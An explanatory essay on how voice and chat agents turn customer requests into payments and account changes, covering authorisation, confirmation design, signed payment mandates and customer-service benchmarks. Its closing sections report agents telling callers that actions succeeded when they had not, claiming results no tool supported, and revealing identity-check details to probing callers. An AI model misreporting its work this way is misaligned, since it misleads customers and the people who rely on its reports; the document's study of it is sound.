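# When a Spoken or Typed Request Sets Off an Institution's Decision: Authorisation, Feedback, Contestation and Accountability

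## From a request to an institutional act

A voice agent is a computer program that holds a spoken conversation with a person, works out what the person wants and sends commands to other software to carry it out. A chat agent does the same with typed text. Companies put these agents on telephone lines and in apps and household speakers, and customers use them to pay bills, reschedule deliveries or book a table.

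According to *Voice Agents*, a survey of the field by Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), older dialogue systems could already reach outside services, but they did so through separate modules, each with an identifiable job. Many newer agents give much of that work to one large language model, a program that generates text (and in some cases speech) from patterns in its training data. This makes conversation smoother, but it also makes it harder to trace where a decision came from.

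An utterance is what a person says or types in one turn. An institutional consequence is a change in that person's standing with an organisation, such as a payment, a cancellation, a refusal or a block on an account. The system of record, which sits between the two, is the organisation's authoritative database. If it shows a bill as unpaid, the company treats the customer as owing the money, regardless of what anyone said on the phone.

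### One phone call, step by step

In a constructed example, a woman rings her electricity company about a bill for $65.52, with the television on behind her. She tells the voice agent, "I'll pay sixty-five fifty-two on Friday." She means that she will pay the bill herself on Friday, when she gets her wages. The setting resembles the one in *VAmoS Part Deux* (2026), a test of voice agents in which an agent named Rory answers a utility's billing line. Rory can explain bills, take payments, arrange instalments and change billing preferences.

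A voice system has to be activated before it can interpret a request. A smart speaker normally waits for a wake word. On a phone call the line is already open, so the software has to decide which sounds are speech, who is speaking and whether the words are meant for the agent. Each of these is a separate technical problem with its own detectors. When the detectors fail, the result is a false activation, in which the system starts to listen or act although nobody addressed it. A newsreader's voice in the background might only make the agent stop mid-sentence. It would be much worse if the agent asked for consent and mistook a "yes" from a game show for the caller's answer.

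Speech recognition then turns the sound into words, though some newer models work directly on the sound without a transcript. Error rates can mislead because errors differ so much in their consequences. Xu and colleagues observe that one wrong number or name can change the whole operation even when every other word is right. If a burst of applause covers the end of the caller's sentence, "sixty-five fifty-two" becomes "sixty-five fifty", which leaves the bill two cents short. *τ-Voice* (2026), another test of voice agents, instructs its agent to have customers spell out names, e-mail addresses and customer numbers letter by letter in case the audio is unclear, and amounts of money deserve similar care.

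Even a perfect transcript needs interpretation. "I'll pay sixty-five fifty-two on Friday" could be a promise, an instruction to charge a stored card on Friday, or a request for a formal payment arrangement. If the agent has just asked an identity question, the number could also be the answer, since Rory's line accepts either the last bill amount or the last four digits of a card as proof of identity. Under Rory's rules, a promise to pay later must not be recorded as a payment. In the constructed call, that mistake would leave the account showing nothing owed although no money had arrived. The customer might learn of it only when the company notices the missing payment and starts to chase her.

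Interpretation also has a timing problem, because people correct themselves as they talk. Suppose the caller goes on to say "on Friday, no, Monday." Xu and colleagues distinguish the moment when a speaker stops from the "commitment boundary", the moment when a system lets its current reading of the request govern stored data or an action. The software can simply drop "Friday" before this boundary, but afterwards other programs may already depend on it, and somebody has to cancel or undo something. A system that starts to prepare its command while the caller is still speaking can reply faster, but it needs a reliable way to discard that work.

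The next step is authentication, which checks who is speaking. Rory's line requires the account number, the full name and one further detail. The checking software reports only whether the whole set matches, so a stranger cannot learn which item was wrong. Three failures block further attempts. All account tools stay locked until the check succeeds, but the caller can still reach a human. *τ-Knowledge* (2026), a test built around written company policies, has its agent require two correct items out of date of birth, e-mail address, phone number and postal address, all of which a former flatmate could supply. The check can also lock the rightful customer out of her account if she is misheard three times over the television.

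Authorisation is permission for a particular act, given by someone entitled to give it. Designers often rely on authentication instead. *Telephony Voice Agent for Banking Services* (2026) describes a phone agent that looks up the caller's number in the bank's database, asks for a PIN before critical tasks such as deactivating a card, and then treats the caller as authorised. If the agent has misunderstood the request, it can take a correct PIN as permission for an act the caller never asked for. Rory's rules come closer to authorisation because they tie consent to the act. The agent must quote the terms of a payment arrangement before creating it, and must confirm the e-mail address before switching a customer to paperless bills. In the constructed call, charging the woman's card just because she had proved who she was would be a failure of authorisation.

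The model cannot change the company's database directly. It writes a tool call, a structured command that makes another program read or change something. An invented example is `take_payment(amount=65.52)`. The command can name the wrong operation, as this one does, or the right operation with the wrong details. Good design can prevent some of these errors. On Rory's line, the tools use the account that passed the identity check and ignore any account number from the model, so a wrong digit cannot cause another customer to be charged.

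The billing software now receives the command, applies its own rules and changes the system of record, unless something prevents it, such as an expired card. The connection may also drop after the charge goes through but before confirmation arrives, and a program that then retries will charge the customer twice.

The last step is the spoken report. The obvious failure is for the model to say "that's all taken care of" after the card company has declined the payment. Rory's rules require an accurate account of a decline, but at this step the designers have only a rule to rely on. *VAmoS Part Deux* notes about the identity check that locking a tool keeps the model from retrieving account facts but cannot keep it from inventing them. Locking a tool also cannot keep the model from inventing results.

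### Producing a command, sending it, and finding out what it did

In ordinary talk, "the agent paid the bill" describes one event. There are at least three, and they can come apart.

When the model produces a call, it has only written the text of a command. No money has moved, and a supervising program can still discard the command. Once the call is sent, the billing software has received it, but may reject it, queue it, or accept it and then fail halfway. To establish what happened, a person or program has to read the account afterwards, check whether the entry is there, and compare the result with what the customer wanted. Reading the account alone would not reveal the error in the constructed call, where the $65.52 payment looks correct but the woman had not asked for any payment.

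Xu and colleagues use the term "agency closure" for the full sequence in which an agent executes an authorised action, observes the resulting state, checks it against the intended one, repairs any mismatch, and reports to the user. They find that the field measures the early parts of this sequence far better than the late ones. For example, DuplexSLA, one system they discuss, produces speech and commands on a shared clock, and its developers scored the commands by whether function and details matched an answer key. An agent can score very well on this test even if no real service would accept its commands.

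When the component that made a decision also reports its success, the report is not an independent observation. A readback therefore differs from a receipt. In a readback, the agent repeats the request before acting so that the user can correct it ("You'd like to pay $65.52 today, is that right?"). A receipt states what was done, and its contents come from the system of record after the act. A caller hears both in the same voice, possibly ten seconds apart, and can easily mistake one for the other.

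### Whose agent is it?

Rory is polite to callers and may help them, but works for the utility. The utility is both the deployer, the organisation that puts an agent into use with the public, and the principal, the party on whose behalf the agent acts. This is the arrangement that most customers meet today. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, found in *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026) that businesses were using agents for bounded jobs such as service requests and refunds. In March 2026 the agents' authority in dealings with consumers was still limited, and they often passed cases to humans.

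The customer can also use an agent of her own, which might ring the utility or shop on a retailer's site for her. She is then the principal, and the institution has to work out whether the program is really acting for her. It may also prefer not to deal with the program at all. Amazon has blocked ChatGPT and Meta's shopping agent Muse from scraping its store, according to Modern Retail's *Amazon says more than 400M customers have used Alexa for Shopping* (2026), though its chief executive, Andy Jassy, says he expects to work with outside agents eventually. AdExchanger's *Unrealized AI Investments Drag Amazon's Income* (2026) reported that Jassy also told investors that few customers yet do much shopping this way. He may well be right, but he was talking about rivals to his own product, and Constantin (2026), in *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta's Muse*, quotes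 him in the same week calling outside agents "still not great". Amazon's blocking also limits how many customers can shop there through outside agents.

A background engine can also score, flag or decide on the basis of what a person says, without any request from that person. The CMA lists fraud detection among the kinds of AI that consumers already encounter, usually without a conversation. In the constructed call, a second program on the same line could treat "I'll pay on Friday" as a sign of money trouble and mark the account while Rory is explaining the standing charge. The woman would get no readback, because she made no request of that program, and she may well get no receipt.

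### What Alexa can do, and how many people use it

Amazon's assistants give some idea of how common this has become in everyday life. Alexa+, the company's voice assistant rebuilt on generative AI, became widely available in the United States in February 2026. Alexa for Shopping, called Rufus until May 2026, is the related assistant in Amazon's store. Customers can type or speak to it in the app, on the website and on Echo Show screens.

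At the end of October 2026, Amazon extended Alexa for Shopping to more than 100 everyday actions. According to Amazon, a customer can ask it to skip or reschedule a recurring order, change delivery instructions, trace a refund or explain an unfamiliar charge. *Alexa can now manage your Amazon billing complaints, subscription changes, and more* (Sood, 2026) reported that the new features are for customers in the United States. The word "complaints" in that title is an overstatement, because Amazon's examples are questions about charges and refunds, and asking about a charge does not amount to disputing it.

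Some of the assistant's features come closer than others to spending money unattended. A scheduled action fills the customer's cart and leaves her to review it and check out. Auto Buy completes the purchase with her default payment method when an item drops to the price she set, which may be long after she set it. According to Techlicious, Auto Buy requires a Prime membership and covers only goods that ship from Amazon's warehouses. With Buy for Me, the customer taps a button to have Amazon place the order at another merchant's shop, using her stored address and card. The assistant can therefore fall under two of the arrangements above, because it is the institution's agent in Amazon's own store but acts for the customer in another merchant's store, although Amazon still runs it.

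The usage figures come from Amazon itself and are imprecise. In Modern Retail's *Amazon says customers make three times more purchases on Alexa+*, an interview from March 2026, an Amazon director put the number of Alexa+ users at "tens of millions" and claimed three times as many purchases as on the older Alexa. By 28 October Amazon (2026) was writing of "hundreds of millions of customers" who use "the new Alexa experiences", which could include the shopping assistant as well as Alexa+. Amazon had earlier stated, in its launch post for Alexa for Shopping, that Alexa+ is available on hundreds of millions of devices, but those devices may not be in use. Other countries are further behind. Japan got an early-access version on 29 October, according to ケータイ Watch's *アマゾン「Alexa+」、提供開始 月額3000円でプライム会員は無料* (2026), and Spain has hundreds of thousands of early-access users, according to laSexta's *Alexa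 celebra en 2026 su mayor transformación* (2026).

Amazon claims that Alexa for Shopping had more than 400 million customers in twelve months, up from 350 million at the end of July. That exceeds the population of the United States, where Amazon launched the assistant under its present name, so the figure must include customers elsewhere or count accounts rather than people. It also covers months when the product was still called Rufus, and presumably counts a shopper who once typed a question the same as one who has handed over all her standing orders. Jassy also said that US customers who shop with Alexa spend 50% more per order. IBTimes UK's *Amazon Earnings Miss Wall Street Targets* (2026) cautioned that Amazon gave no breakdown and that the comparison does not show that Alexa causes the higher spending. People planning a large order may be more likely to ask for help.

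It is safe to conclude that a great many people have used an assistant that can change orders and spend money. It is much less clear how many have let it do so, and none of these figures measures mistakes.

### What a screen shows

Suppose the woman with the electricity bill had used the company's website. A typical payment page shows the balance, the amount she is about to pay, the date, the card and a link to the terms, above a button labelled with the action it performs. When she presses it, the page shows a new balance and a reference number. The website keeps the terms, the state of her account and the result in one place, so she can look back and forth between the details, which come directly from the billing system rather than through an agent's paraphrase.

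In speech, she hears the same items one at a time, so to compare the amount with the date she has to remember one or ask again. More importantly, she no longer has a second view of her account. If the agent mistook her promise for an instruction, its spoken summary may well rest on the same misunderstanding, and she cannot tell from a confident tone whether the operation worked. Typed chat helps in part because she can scroll back and keep a copy, but the copy proves only what the agent wrote, which may differ from what the database holds.

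Screens have flaws too. The CMA has taken action over websites that rush customers with false claims of urgency, and plenty of people click past terms without reading them. But a screen makes the information available to anyone who looks. A voice service can do the same by sending a text message or showing the details on a display. Amazon's scheduled actions work roughly this way, with the customer making the request in conversation but seeing the full cart before she pays. Auto Buy is convenient because it skips that final review.

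### Four questions about one charge

Suppose the constructed call goes wrong and the agent charges the woman's card on Tuesday, three days before her wages arrive. Her position then depends on four questions.

Authorisation concerns who permitted the act. The customer will say that she promised to pay on Friday. The company can reply that she passed the identity check and said "I'll pay". The answer depends largely on whether the agent explicitly proposed the charge and gave her a chance to refuse before making it.

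Feedback is how she learns what the agent did. With a text message receipt, she would know within a minute, while she could still stop the payment or move money. If she heard only "you're all set", she will learn about the payment from her bank.

Contestation means that she can challenge the outcome and have somebody review it, reverse it or compensate her. She needs evidence to do this, but the company holds the recording, the tool call and the account entry. *Agentic AI and consumers* warns that opaque decisions make it harder for people to understand an unfair outcome, challenge it or seek redress.

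Accountability is about whether the utility, the firm that supplied the software, or the woman herself answers for the charge. The CMA says that UK consumer law applies whether a person or an AI makes the decision, and that a business remains responsible for how it treats its customers. A separate literature covers attribution, the legal rule that treats an automated act as the act of a particular person or organisation.

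Answering one of these questions well does not answer the others. The company could send a prompt and accurate receipt for a charge that nobody authorised, or refund the money while denying that it did anything wrong. With background engines, feedback comes first, because the woman cannot challenge a mark on her account, or ask who put it there, until she knows it exists.

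## When a system should ask before it acts

Answering a confirmation question takes the customer a few seconds. A system that acts on a misheard request can do her far more harm, but systems get most requests right, and one that asks for confirmation every time soon becomes tiresome. Psychologists have studied how people handle this trade-off in conversation, and decision theory gives a way to calculate it for a machine.

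### How speakers check that they have understood each other

In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) start from the observation that saying something does not guarantee that anyone has understood it. In one of their examples, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. On their account, he had not succeeded in asking his question until he had confirmed what she heard. They use the term "grounding" for the process in which two people work towards a shared belief that the listener has understood the speaker well enough for their current purposes.

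A listener may not notice that someone spoke, may not catch the words, or may catch the words but misunderstand them. A voice agent with a perfect transcript can still misunderstand a request. For example, "a ticket to Birmingham on Friday" could mean the city in England or the one in Alabama.

People therefore look for positive evidence that they have been understood, such as an "uh huh" or a reply that makes sense. When a detail has to be exact, they repeat it word for word. Clark and Brennan report that customers of British directory enquiries repeated the number they received over 70% of the time. Repetition can expose a mistake that an "uh huh" would hide. In another exchange, a caller gives his address as forty-nine Skipton Place, the listener repeats "forty-one", and the caller corrects him by saying "nine".

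The British operators always split numbers of seven or more digits into groups to spare the listener's memory. Brennan, in *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, observes that people check understanding in larger portions by e-mail than in conversation. An agent that recites the destination, date, time, fare, baggage allowance and cancellation terms all at once is speaking a portion better suited to text, and the customer's "yes" may cover only the items she still remembers.

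Grounding concerns understanding, not permission. The theory also gives no figure for how much certainty is enough, and the two sides may disagree. Clark and Brennan imagine a father who keeps testing whether his five-year-old has understood a game long after the boy is satisfied. On a service call, the company usually decides when to stop checking, although the customer may have more to lose.

### Acting, asking or doing nothing

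In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz treated the question as one of expected utility, the value of each possible outcome weighted by its probability. When a Microsoft Outlook user opened an e-mail, his test system, LookOut, analysed it to estimate the probability that she wanted to schedule something. Its developers had trained it on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar. Depending on the estimate, LookOut did nothing, asked whether she wanted help, or opened the calendar and filled in a draft appointment.

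Leaving questions aside for a moment, there are four outcomes. The user either wants the service or does not, and the system either acts or does not. As the probability that she wants it rises, acting becomes more attractive and inaction less so, and at some threshold the two are equally good. Solving for that point gives:

threshold = harm of an unwanted act ÷ (harm of an unwanted act + benefit of a wanted one)

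If an unwanted act does nine times as much harm as a wanted one does good, the system should be at least 90% sure that the act is wanted before it acts.

Asking is usually better than acting wrongly, but worse than doing the right thing unprompted. It therefore tends to be the best choice when the probability that the user wants the action falls in a middle range, with inaction better below that range and action better above it. The range depends on the user's situation. An unwanted window does more harm to a user who is concentrating on other work, so the system needs to be surer before it opens one. If she is in a hurry, failing to help does more harm, so the system can act when it is less sure.

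Horvitz also wanted wrong guesses to do little harm. LookOut left a draft that the user could edit or discard, and when it could not identify the day of a meeting, it showed the whole week. Its typical mistake was opening an unwanted window. A voice agent that buys air tickets has no such safeguard unless someone builds one. Doing nothing is also less useful on a call, because the caller rang to get something done, so the agent usually has to either act or ask. LookOut's users could set the thresholds themselves, but on a company's phone line the company sets them.

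### Explicit and implicit confirmation

In an explicit confirmation, the system asks and waits for an answer before acting: "A ticket to Birmingham on Friday for £400. Shall I buy it?" An implicit confirmation includes the system's interpretation in what it says next, as in "What time on Friday would you like to fly to Birmingham?" A customer who meant Monday can object. If she just names a time, the system treats that as acceptance, much as people treat a relevant reply as evidence of understanding.

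Implicit confirmation saves a turn, but it relies on the customer to notice a mistake and interrupt, and on the software to recognise the correction. It also needs a next step, so that she has time to correct the mistake before the agent acts. If the agent says "I'm buying your ticket to Birmingham now", she has about a second to stop it. Implicit confirmation therefore works better for details that the agent collects along the way than for the purchase itself.

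### What a question is worth

A simple formula for deciding when to ask uses four quantities: p is the chance that the system has read the request correctly, W is the harm from a wrong act, A is the burden of asking, and q is the chance that asking catches an error.

If the system acts at once, its expected cost is (1 − p) · W. If it asks, it pays A every time and still suffers the errors that the question misses, so its expected cost is A + (1 − p) · (1 − q) · W. Asking is cheaper when

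(1 − p) · q · W > A

Take p = 0.95 and q = 0.8, so that the system is wrong one time in twenty and the question catches four errors in five. Asking then saves 4% of W on average. If a wrong £400 ticket wastes the whole fare, asking is worth up to £16. For a £2 song, it is worth 8 pence. Suppose the time and patience a question takes are worth 10 pence. The system should then ask about the ticket but buy the song without asking. It could skip the question about the ticket only if its reading of the request were more than 99.97% likely to be right.

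The same arithmetic can help in choosing between ways of asking. Suppose an implicit confirmation costs 1 penny and catches half of the errors. For the song, it yields a net gain of 4 pence, while the explicit question yields a net loss of 2 pence. For the ticket, the explicit question is better, with a net gain of £15.90 against £9.99 for the implicit confirmation.

These figures are invented, and the formula leaves things out. It assumes, for example, that asking never spoils a correct request, although software can mishear "yes" as "no". If that happens to one correct request in a hundred and causes £5 of trouble, it adds nearly 5 pence to the average cost of a question. That hardly matters for the ticket but cancels more than half the value of asking about the song. It is also hard to know p. A speech recogniser's confidence score covers the words, whereas p has to cover the whole reading,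 including Alabama. To estimate p, the deployer would have to compare past requests with what the customers meant.

The rule protects customers only if W includes their losses. If a wrong ticket costs the airline only £6 for a complaint call, the airline will value the question at 24 pence, though it is worth £16 to the customer. The question also gives her a chance to change her mind, which a seller may well count as a cost.

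### Undo, and the habit of saying yes

Being able to reverse an action lowers W. Suppose the airline allows free cancellation for 24 hours, and cancelling causes the customer inconvenience worth £5. If she notices the mistake in time in nine cases out of ten, the average cost of a wrong ticket falls from £400 to £44.50, and asking is worth only £1.78. If she notices in just two cases out of ten, a wrong ticket still costs £321 on average, and asking is worth £12.84. A right to cancel is therefore of little use to customers who don't notice the mistake. A refund may also leave some losses in place. If the electricity company in the constructed call returns the $65.52 a week later, the woman may still have to pay an overdraft fee.

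Habit lowers q, because a customer who has said "yes" to forty correct readbacks may say it to the forty-first without listening. If q drops from 0.8 to 0.2, asking about the ticket saves an average of £4 instead of £16, and the average remaining loss rises from £4 to £16 per ticket.

Applied mechanically, the formula now implies that the system should ask less, just when the customer has lost most of her protection. It would be better to improve the questions. Designers can save confirmations for acts that need them, because each pointless question about a song makes a customer more likely to answer the one about the ticket without thinking. They can also ask questions that a reflexive "yes" doesn't answer, such as "Birmingham in England or Birmingham in Alabama?" Only experiments on spoken consent can establish how closely people really listen.

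### Errors after the "yes"

Suppose a customer who lives in Paris is going to a wedding in England. The agent reads back "Birmingham, Friday, £400" and she says yes. The model then writes its tool call with BHM, the code for the airport in Alabama, instead of BHX, the one in England. The readback was accurate, and even a perfectly attentive customer could not have caught the error, because the model made it after she answered. If 2% of commands go wrong in this way, flawless readbacks will not reduce that rate.

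A preview closes this gap. Before running the actual command, the booking system works out what it would do and shows the customer the result: one passenger to Birmingham, Alabama, no refunds. Once she approves, the system must run that same command, because a new one written by the model may differ from what she approved. The details should reach her on a screen or through a fixed template, because a model that paraphrases them can introduce another error.

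A preview cannot show whether the act succeeded, so she still needs a receipt.

| Safeguard | When the customer gets it | Where the content comes from | Example of an error it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readback | Before the agent sends the command | The agent's reading of the request | Friday instead of Monday | Errors in the command and everything later |
| Preview | Once the command exists, before it takes effect | A trial calculation by the system that will carry it out | Wrong airport, unexpected fee | A failed or repeated transaction |
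| Receipt | After the act | The system of record | Declined payment, double charge | Comes too late to prevent the act |

A cheap, reversible act may need only the receipt. The £400 ticket deserves all three.

### What a "yes" permits

A customer who answers "yes" to "Shall I buy this ticket for £400?" permits one purchase. If she adds "and from now on, rebook me whenever they cancel a flight", she permits a class of acts. A standing instruction such as "buy it when it falls below £300" permits an act later, when a condition is met and possibly when nobody is watching. Amazon's Auto Buy works this way.

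Standing instructions let the system ask fewer questions, but the customer gives them before she knows the facts. The fare may fall because the flight now has two stops, or she may have already booked elsewhere. In the formula, p tends to drop as the instruction gets older. W can grow too, because the system may repeat a misunderstanding. Permission to spend up to $100 every month for a year exposes her to a loss of up to $1,200.

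A usable standing instruction has to specify the item, the highest price (and whether that includes delivery), acceptable sellers, the number of purchases and an expiry date. "Buy it below £300" sets the price limit and may identify the item, but the agent has to ask about the rest or guess.

### Signed payment mandates

Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 as a way to record such permissions. It uses mandates, which are digital documents with cryptographic signatures that let other companies check who approved them and whether anyone has altered them since. According to AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, a checkout mandate shows the merchant what the agent may buy, and a payment mandate shows the payment companies what the agent may pay. The customer approves both on a "Trusted Surface", an interface that must run on predictable code without a language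 model. The designers treat the shopping agent as a potential attacker.

AP2's *Flow Examples* set out what happens when the customer is present:

1. The shopping agent fills a cart, and the merchant signs a description of it.
2. The agent drafts the two mandates and passes them to the trusted surface.
3. The surface displays them, checks the customer's identity (with a fingerprint, for example), obtains her consent and signs them. A code computed from the merchant's description ties both mandates to that cart.
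4. The credential provider, such as a digital wallet, checks the payment mandate and issues a payment token.
5. The merchant compares the checkout mandate with the current cart and starts the payment. Its payment processor checks the payment mandate and the link to the cart.
6. The merchant and the processor send back signed receipts.

The shopper's approval covers only the cart she previewed. If the cart changes afterwards, the codes no longer match and the merchant has to return an error.

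The procedure changes when the customer wants the agent to buy in her absence. AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* gives the example of an instruction to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The agent must first repeat back what it expects to buy, and the customer must confirm this and prove her identity. She then approves "open" mandates, which contain limits instead of a finished cart. The limits can cover items, merchants, dates, the amount of each payment, how often the agent may pay, and a total budget. If the budget is $1,000 and the agent spends $100 each month, the eleventh purchase would fail.

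An open mandate also names the agent's cryptographic key, so that another program cannot use the mandate. When the price falls, the agent signs "closed" mandates for that purchase, and the merchant and the payment companies check them against the limits. A limit that their software does not recognise counts as failed. A merchant that is unsure whether it can meet the request can call the customer back to confirm.

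Under AP2, someone is expected to tell the customer the result. AP2 recommends that the agent notify her and let her manage active mandates, but in the example flows the signed receipts go to the agent and the payment companies. Unless the app passes those receipts on unaltered, she will learn about the purchase from the agent that made it.

AP2 is still unfinished. Its first version covered card payments with the user present, and v0.2 added purchases made when the user is absent, but The Paypers' *Google donates the Agent Payments Protocol to FIDO Alliance* notes that it still has a pre-release version number. Its examples are also inconsistent. The definition of the limit on a single payment requires an amount in cents, and one sample mandate correctly gives 20000 for $200. Another example gives 100.50, which software following the definition would either reject or read as about a dollar.

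Help Net Security's *FIDO Alliance wants to keep AI agents from going rogue* (April 2026) reported that the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, would review and develop AP2 in a working group whose chairs come from Mastercard and Visa. The group has also taken on Verifiable Intent, a framework from Mastercard and Google for keeping evidence of what a user approved. In the August 2026 version of the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP) for agent shopping, AP2 mandates are optional and apply only if both the business and the platform support them.

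There are also rival schemes. McConvey reported in September on efforts to connect them (*Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable*, 2026), and PYMNTS warned merchants in October that there probably won't be a single winner (*The Alphabet Soup of Agentic Standards*, 2026). For now, a shopper cannot assume that a signed mandate backs her agent's purchases.

### A PIN for a spoken payment

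India's Unified Payments Interface (UPI), which moves money directly between bank accounts, offers a simpler model. The National Payments Corporation of India, which runs it, launched a voice service called Hello! UPI in September 2023. The customer says whom she wants to pay and how much, the software turns this into a payment request, and she enters her UPI PIN. Her bank checks the PIN and moves the money only if it is correct, so her spoken request alone cannot release the payment. Since October 2025, customers have also been able to approve some UPI payments on their phones with a fingerprint or their face.

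Because the user types the PIN, people nearby cannot hear it, and the system does not rely on the user's voice to prove identity. This PIN releases a single payment, unlike the PIN for the banking agent described earlier.

The resulting record, though, shows only that the correct PIN accompanied a payment of a certain amount to a certain account. If the software picked the wrong Asha from the customer's contacts and the customer typed her PIN without looking, the bank's entry looks the same as one for a payment she wanted. A signed mandate would preserve more of what she saw. AP2's roadmap includes bank transfers such as UPI, and one of its sample mandates already lists a UPI account as a means of payment.

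### Friction, access and vague permission

Requiring a mandate or PIN can make speech less convenient. Someone who asks for a taxi while washing up has to dry their hands and find their phone. For small, reversible purchases, this seems a good reason not to ask for confirmation, and the formula gives the same result. For a £400 ticket, the delay is minor compared with the possible loss. A standing mandate reduces the friction, but only by giving the system broader permission.

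Accessibility is harder, because the protocol describes the trusted surface as a user interface and has the customer "see" the terms before she approves them. A blind customer with a smartphone may manage with a screen reader. But a caller on a landline has no display, and a person with a severe tremor may be unable to type a PIN, though a voice service is especially useful to both. Predictable code could perhaps read the terms aloud, but the listener would have to remember them all. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, acknowledges that interfaces for agent payments may be "non-standard or invisible" and that disputes will still depend on what the user authorised. He does not explain how a person without a screen would approve a mandate. If that person gives her PIN to a neighbour, the record will show that she approved everything the neighbour does with it.

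Vague mandates are the most serious problem. In another AP2 example, a customer asks the agent to buy two concert tickets "close to the main stage" for no more than $1,000. Software can check the price, but the protocol defines no limit for closeness. The agent can turn the phrase into a list of acceptable tickets before the customer signs, or engineers can define a new kind of limit, but either way somebody has to decide what "close" means. The agent normally drafts the mandate, and the specification doesn't define how it works out what the customer wants, so the mandate may already contain a misreading when she approves it.

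The phrase "non-repudiable proof of intent" in AP2's documentation is too strong. The signature is good evidence that the customer, or someone with her phone and her fingerprint, approved a particular text. If she approved it by reflex, the merchant has excellent evidence that she agreed to a purchase she never wanted, and she may find it harder to challenge than a misunderstanding on the phone. Whether the law holds her to the purchase is a separate question, and the specification leaves it to others to decide how its records are used in disputes.

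## Tests of voice agents on customer-service tasks

Whether an agent should ask before it acts depends partly on how often it misreads a request or gets the command wrong. The ticket example used invented error rates. Researchers have measured such rates on working agents, though with simulated customers and accounts.

### How a test call works

In most of these tests, a second AI system plays the customer. Its instructions give it a name, an account number and something to ask for, none of which the agent sees in advance. The agent has a written company policy and a set of tools that read and change a practice database. The two talk until the call ends, and software then checks what the agent did. Meyer, Shayegan and colleagues (2026), in *VAmoS Bench*, trace this design to τ-bench, a test of text-based agents. Spoken conversation adds mishearing, interruptions and badly timed replies.

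In one task from *VAmoS Part Deux*, the caller asks whether she gets paperless bills and then asks to switch to them. To pass, the agent must check her identity, tell her the current setting, read the e-mail address aloud, wait for her answer and only then make the change. The usual score for a set of such tasks is pass@1, the share that an agent completes on a single attempt. There is no partial credit, so an agent that does everything right except read out the address fails the task.

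The score also depends on what the checking software looks at. The simplest method compares the final state of the database with the state it should be in. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a set of 555 tasks from the software company Salesforce, also checks "protected state", the records that an agent should leave alone. But a database check does not cover what the agent said or the order of its actions. Meyer and colleagues therefore had a language model read the full record of each call, including the conversation, the tool calls and their results. They tested eleven agents in 3,300 calls to a fictional bank's card line, and completion rates ranged from 43.0% to 71.0%.

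Some of the failures in those calls would have left no trace in the database. The agents resisted crude pressure well. For example, they passed 32 of 33 calls in which the caller claimed to be a bank employee. But they passed only 13 of 33 when callers tried to find out which identity detail they had got wrong. An agent that reveals this can help a thief guess better next time, even if it refuses to touch the account. The agents also skipped a step in the bank's policy, which requires them to offer a freeze on a lost card before replacing it. When callers demanded a replacement without the freeze, the agents passed only 1 of 33 calls.

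### Fourteen systems on a utility's billing line

The same company, Veris AI, ran a harder test in September 2026, which *VAmoS Part Deux* calls VAmoS Energy. It is set on Rory's billing line and has 100 tasks, each with two to four requests (64 have four). The researchers built 24 customer accounts from modelled data on electricity use in Pennsylvania homes. Every call gets a fresh copy of the billing and loan services, so a mistake in one call cannot affect the next. The callers are calm or angry, and the background is either quiet or has street noise, café chatter or a television.

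A call passes only if it meets three conditions. The agent must not open the account or reveal anything before the identity check succeeds. It must make exactly the right account changes, in the right order and with the right values. It must also meet any other requirements of the task, such as quoting an amount correctly. Fourteen systems attempted each task three times, for a total of 4,200 calls. The researchers discarded 402 calls in which the test had gone wrong, leaving 3,798. Usually the simulated caller had strayed from its instructions.

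The fourteen systems completed between 17.3% and 44.7% of their tasks, and 29.1% overall. xAI's Grok Voice came first at 44.7%, followed by Google's Gemini 3.8 Live at 40.1% and OpenAI's GPT-Live 1 at 39.2%, but their margins of error overlap, so the order at the top is unsettled. Six of the systems used the same language model, gpt-4.1-mini, and their completion rates ranged from 17.3% to 36.4%. Speech recognition, timing and how the parts are connected evidently matter a great deal, so a company can predict rather little about how its calls will go from its supplier's choice of model alone.

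The agents respected the identity gate in 99.0% of the calls that received a verdict, but made the required account changes correctly in only 54.8%. The first figure slightly overstates how well the agents did. The lock on Rory's account tools accounts for much of it, and an agent that never manages to identify the customer still gets credit for the gate if it reveals nothing. Refusing is also easier than acting. Even so, the contrast is relevant to design, because the agents almost never broke the rule that the designers had enforced in code but failed nearly half the time when the model had to work out which change to make and with which values.

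Background speech lowered completion rates the most. Agents completed 38.7% of calls from a quiet room, 41.4% with street noise, 27.4% from a café and 8.6% with a television on. The slightly higher rate with street noise probably reflects chance or the mix of tasks. The television audio came from a technology news programme, and some agents answered the presenter or cut off their own replies, which are false activations in the middle of a call. Nine of the fourteen systems completed fewer than 5% of the television calls. *VAmoS Part Deux* notes that some of its own settings made the results worse. For instance, the connection to OpenAI's Realtime models ran without noise reduction, and the one to a platform called Vapi had its noise filter switched off. With better settings, agents might complete many more of these calls, but a deployer would have to know to change them.

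### The caller thinks it worked

At the end of each call, the simulated caller reports whether its request was met. It reported success on 2,072 calls, but 1,122 of these (54.2%) failed the check.

*VAmoS Part Deux* explains that the caller hears an assurance such as "your payment is recorded" but cannot see whether any tool recorded the right amount. A real customer who phones and gets no receipt is in the same position.

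The 54.2% of satisfied callers whose calls failed did not necessarily end up with a wrong entry in their accounts. A call also fails if the agent makes the right change but leaves out a figure it had to state, or if it agrees to something the policy forbids. In the latter case, the caller may be satisfied because the agent broke the rules. *VAmoS Part Deux* does not break the 1,122 calls down by cause of failure. Among the satisfied callers' calls, 45.8% passed, compared with 29.1% of all counted calls, so satisfaction is some evidence that a call passed, but not enough to rely on.

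Probably only a minority of these callers had heard an outright falsehood, judging by the earlier bank test. Meyer and colleagues reviewed 1,290 failed checks from that test and found 27 explicit mismatches, about 2%, between what an agent said and what it did. This is a minimum, because they counted only mismatches that the grader's explanation spelled out. In 14 cases the agent claimed something that no tool result supported, in four it contradicted a tool result, and in nine it announced something too early or misdescribed the existing state of the account. One agent told a caller that it had cancelled a pending card replacement and ordered a new one, when it had only placed an order.

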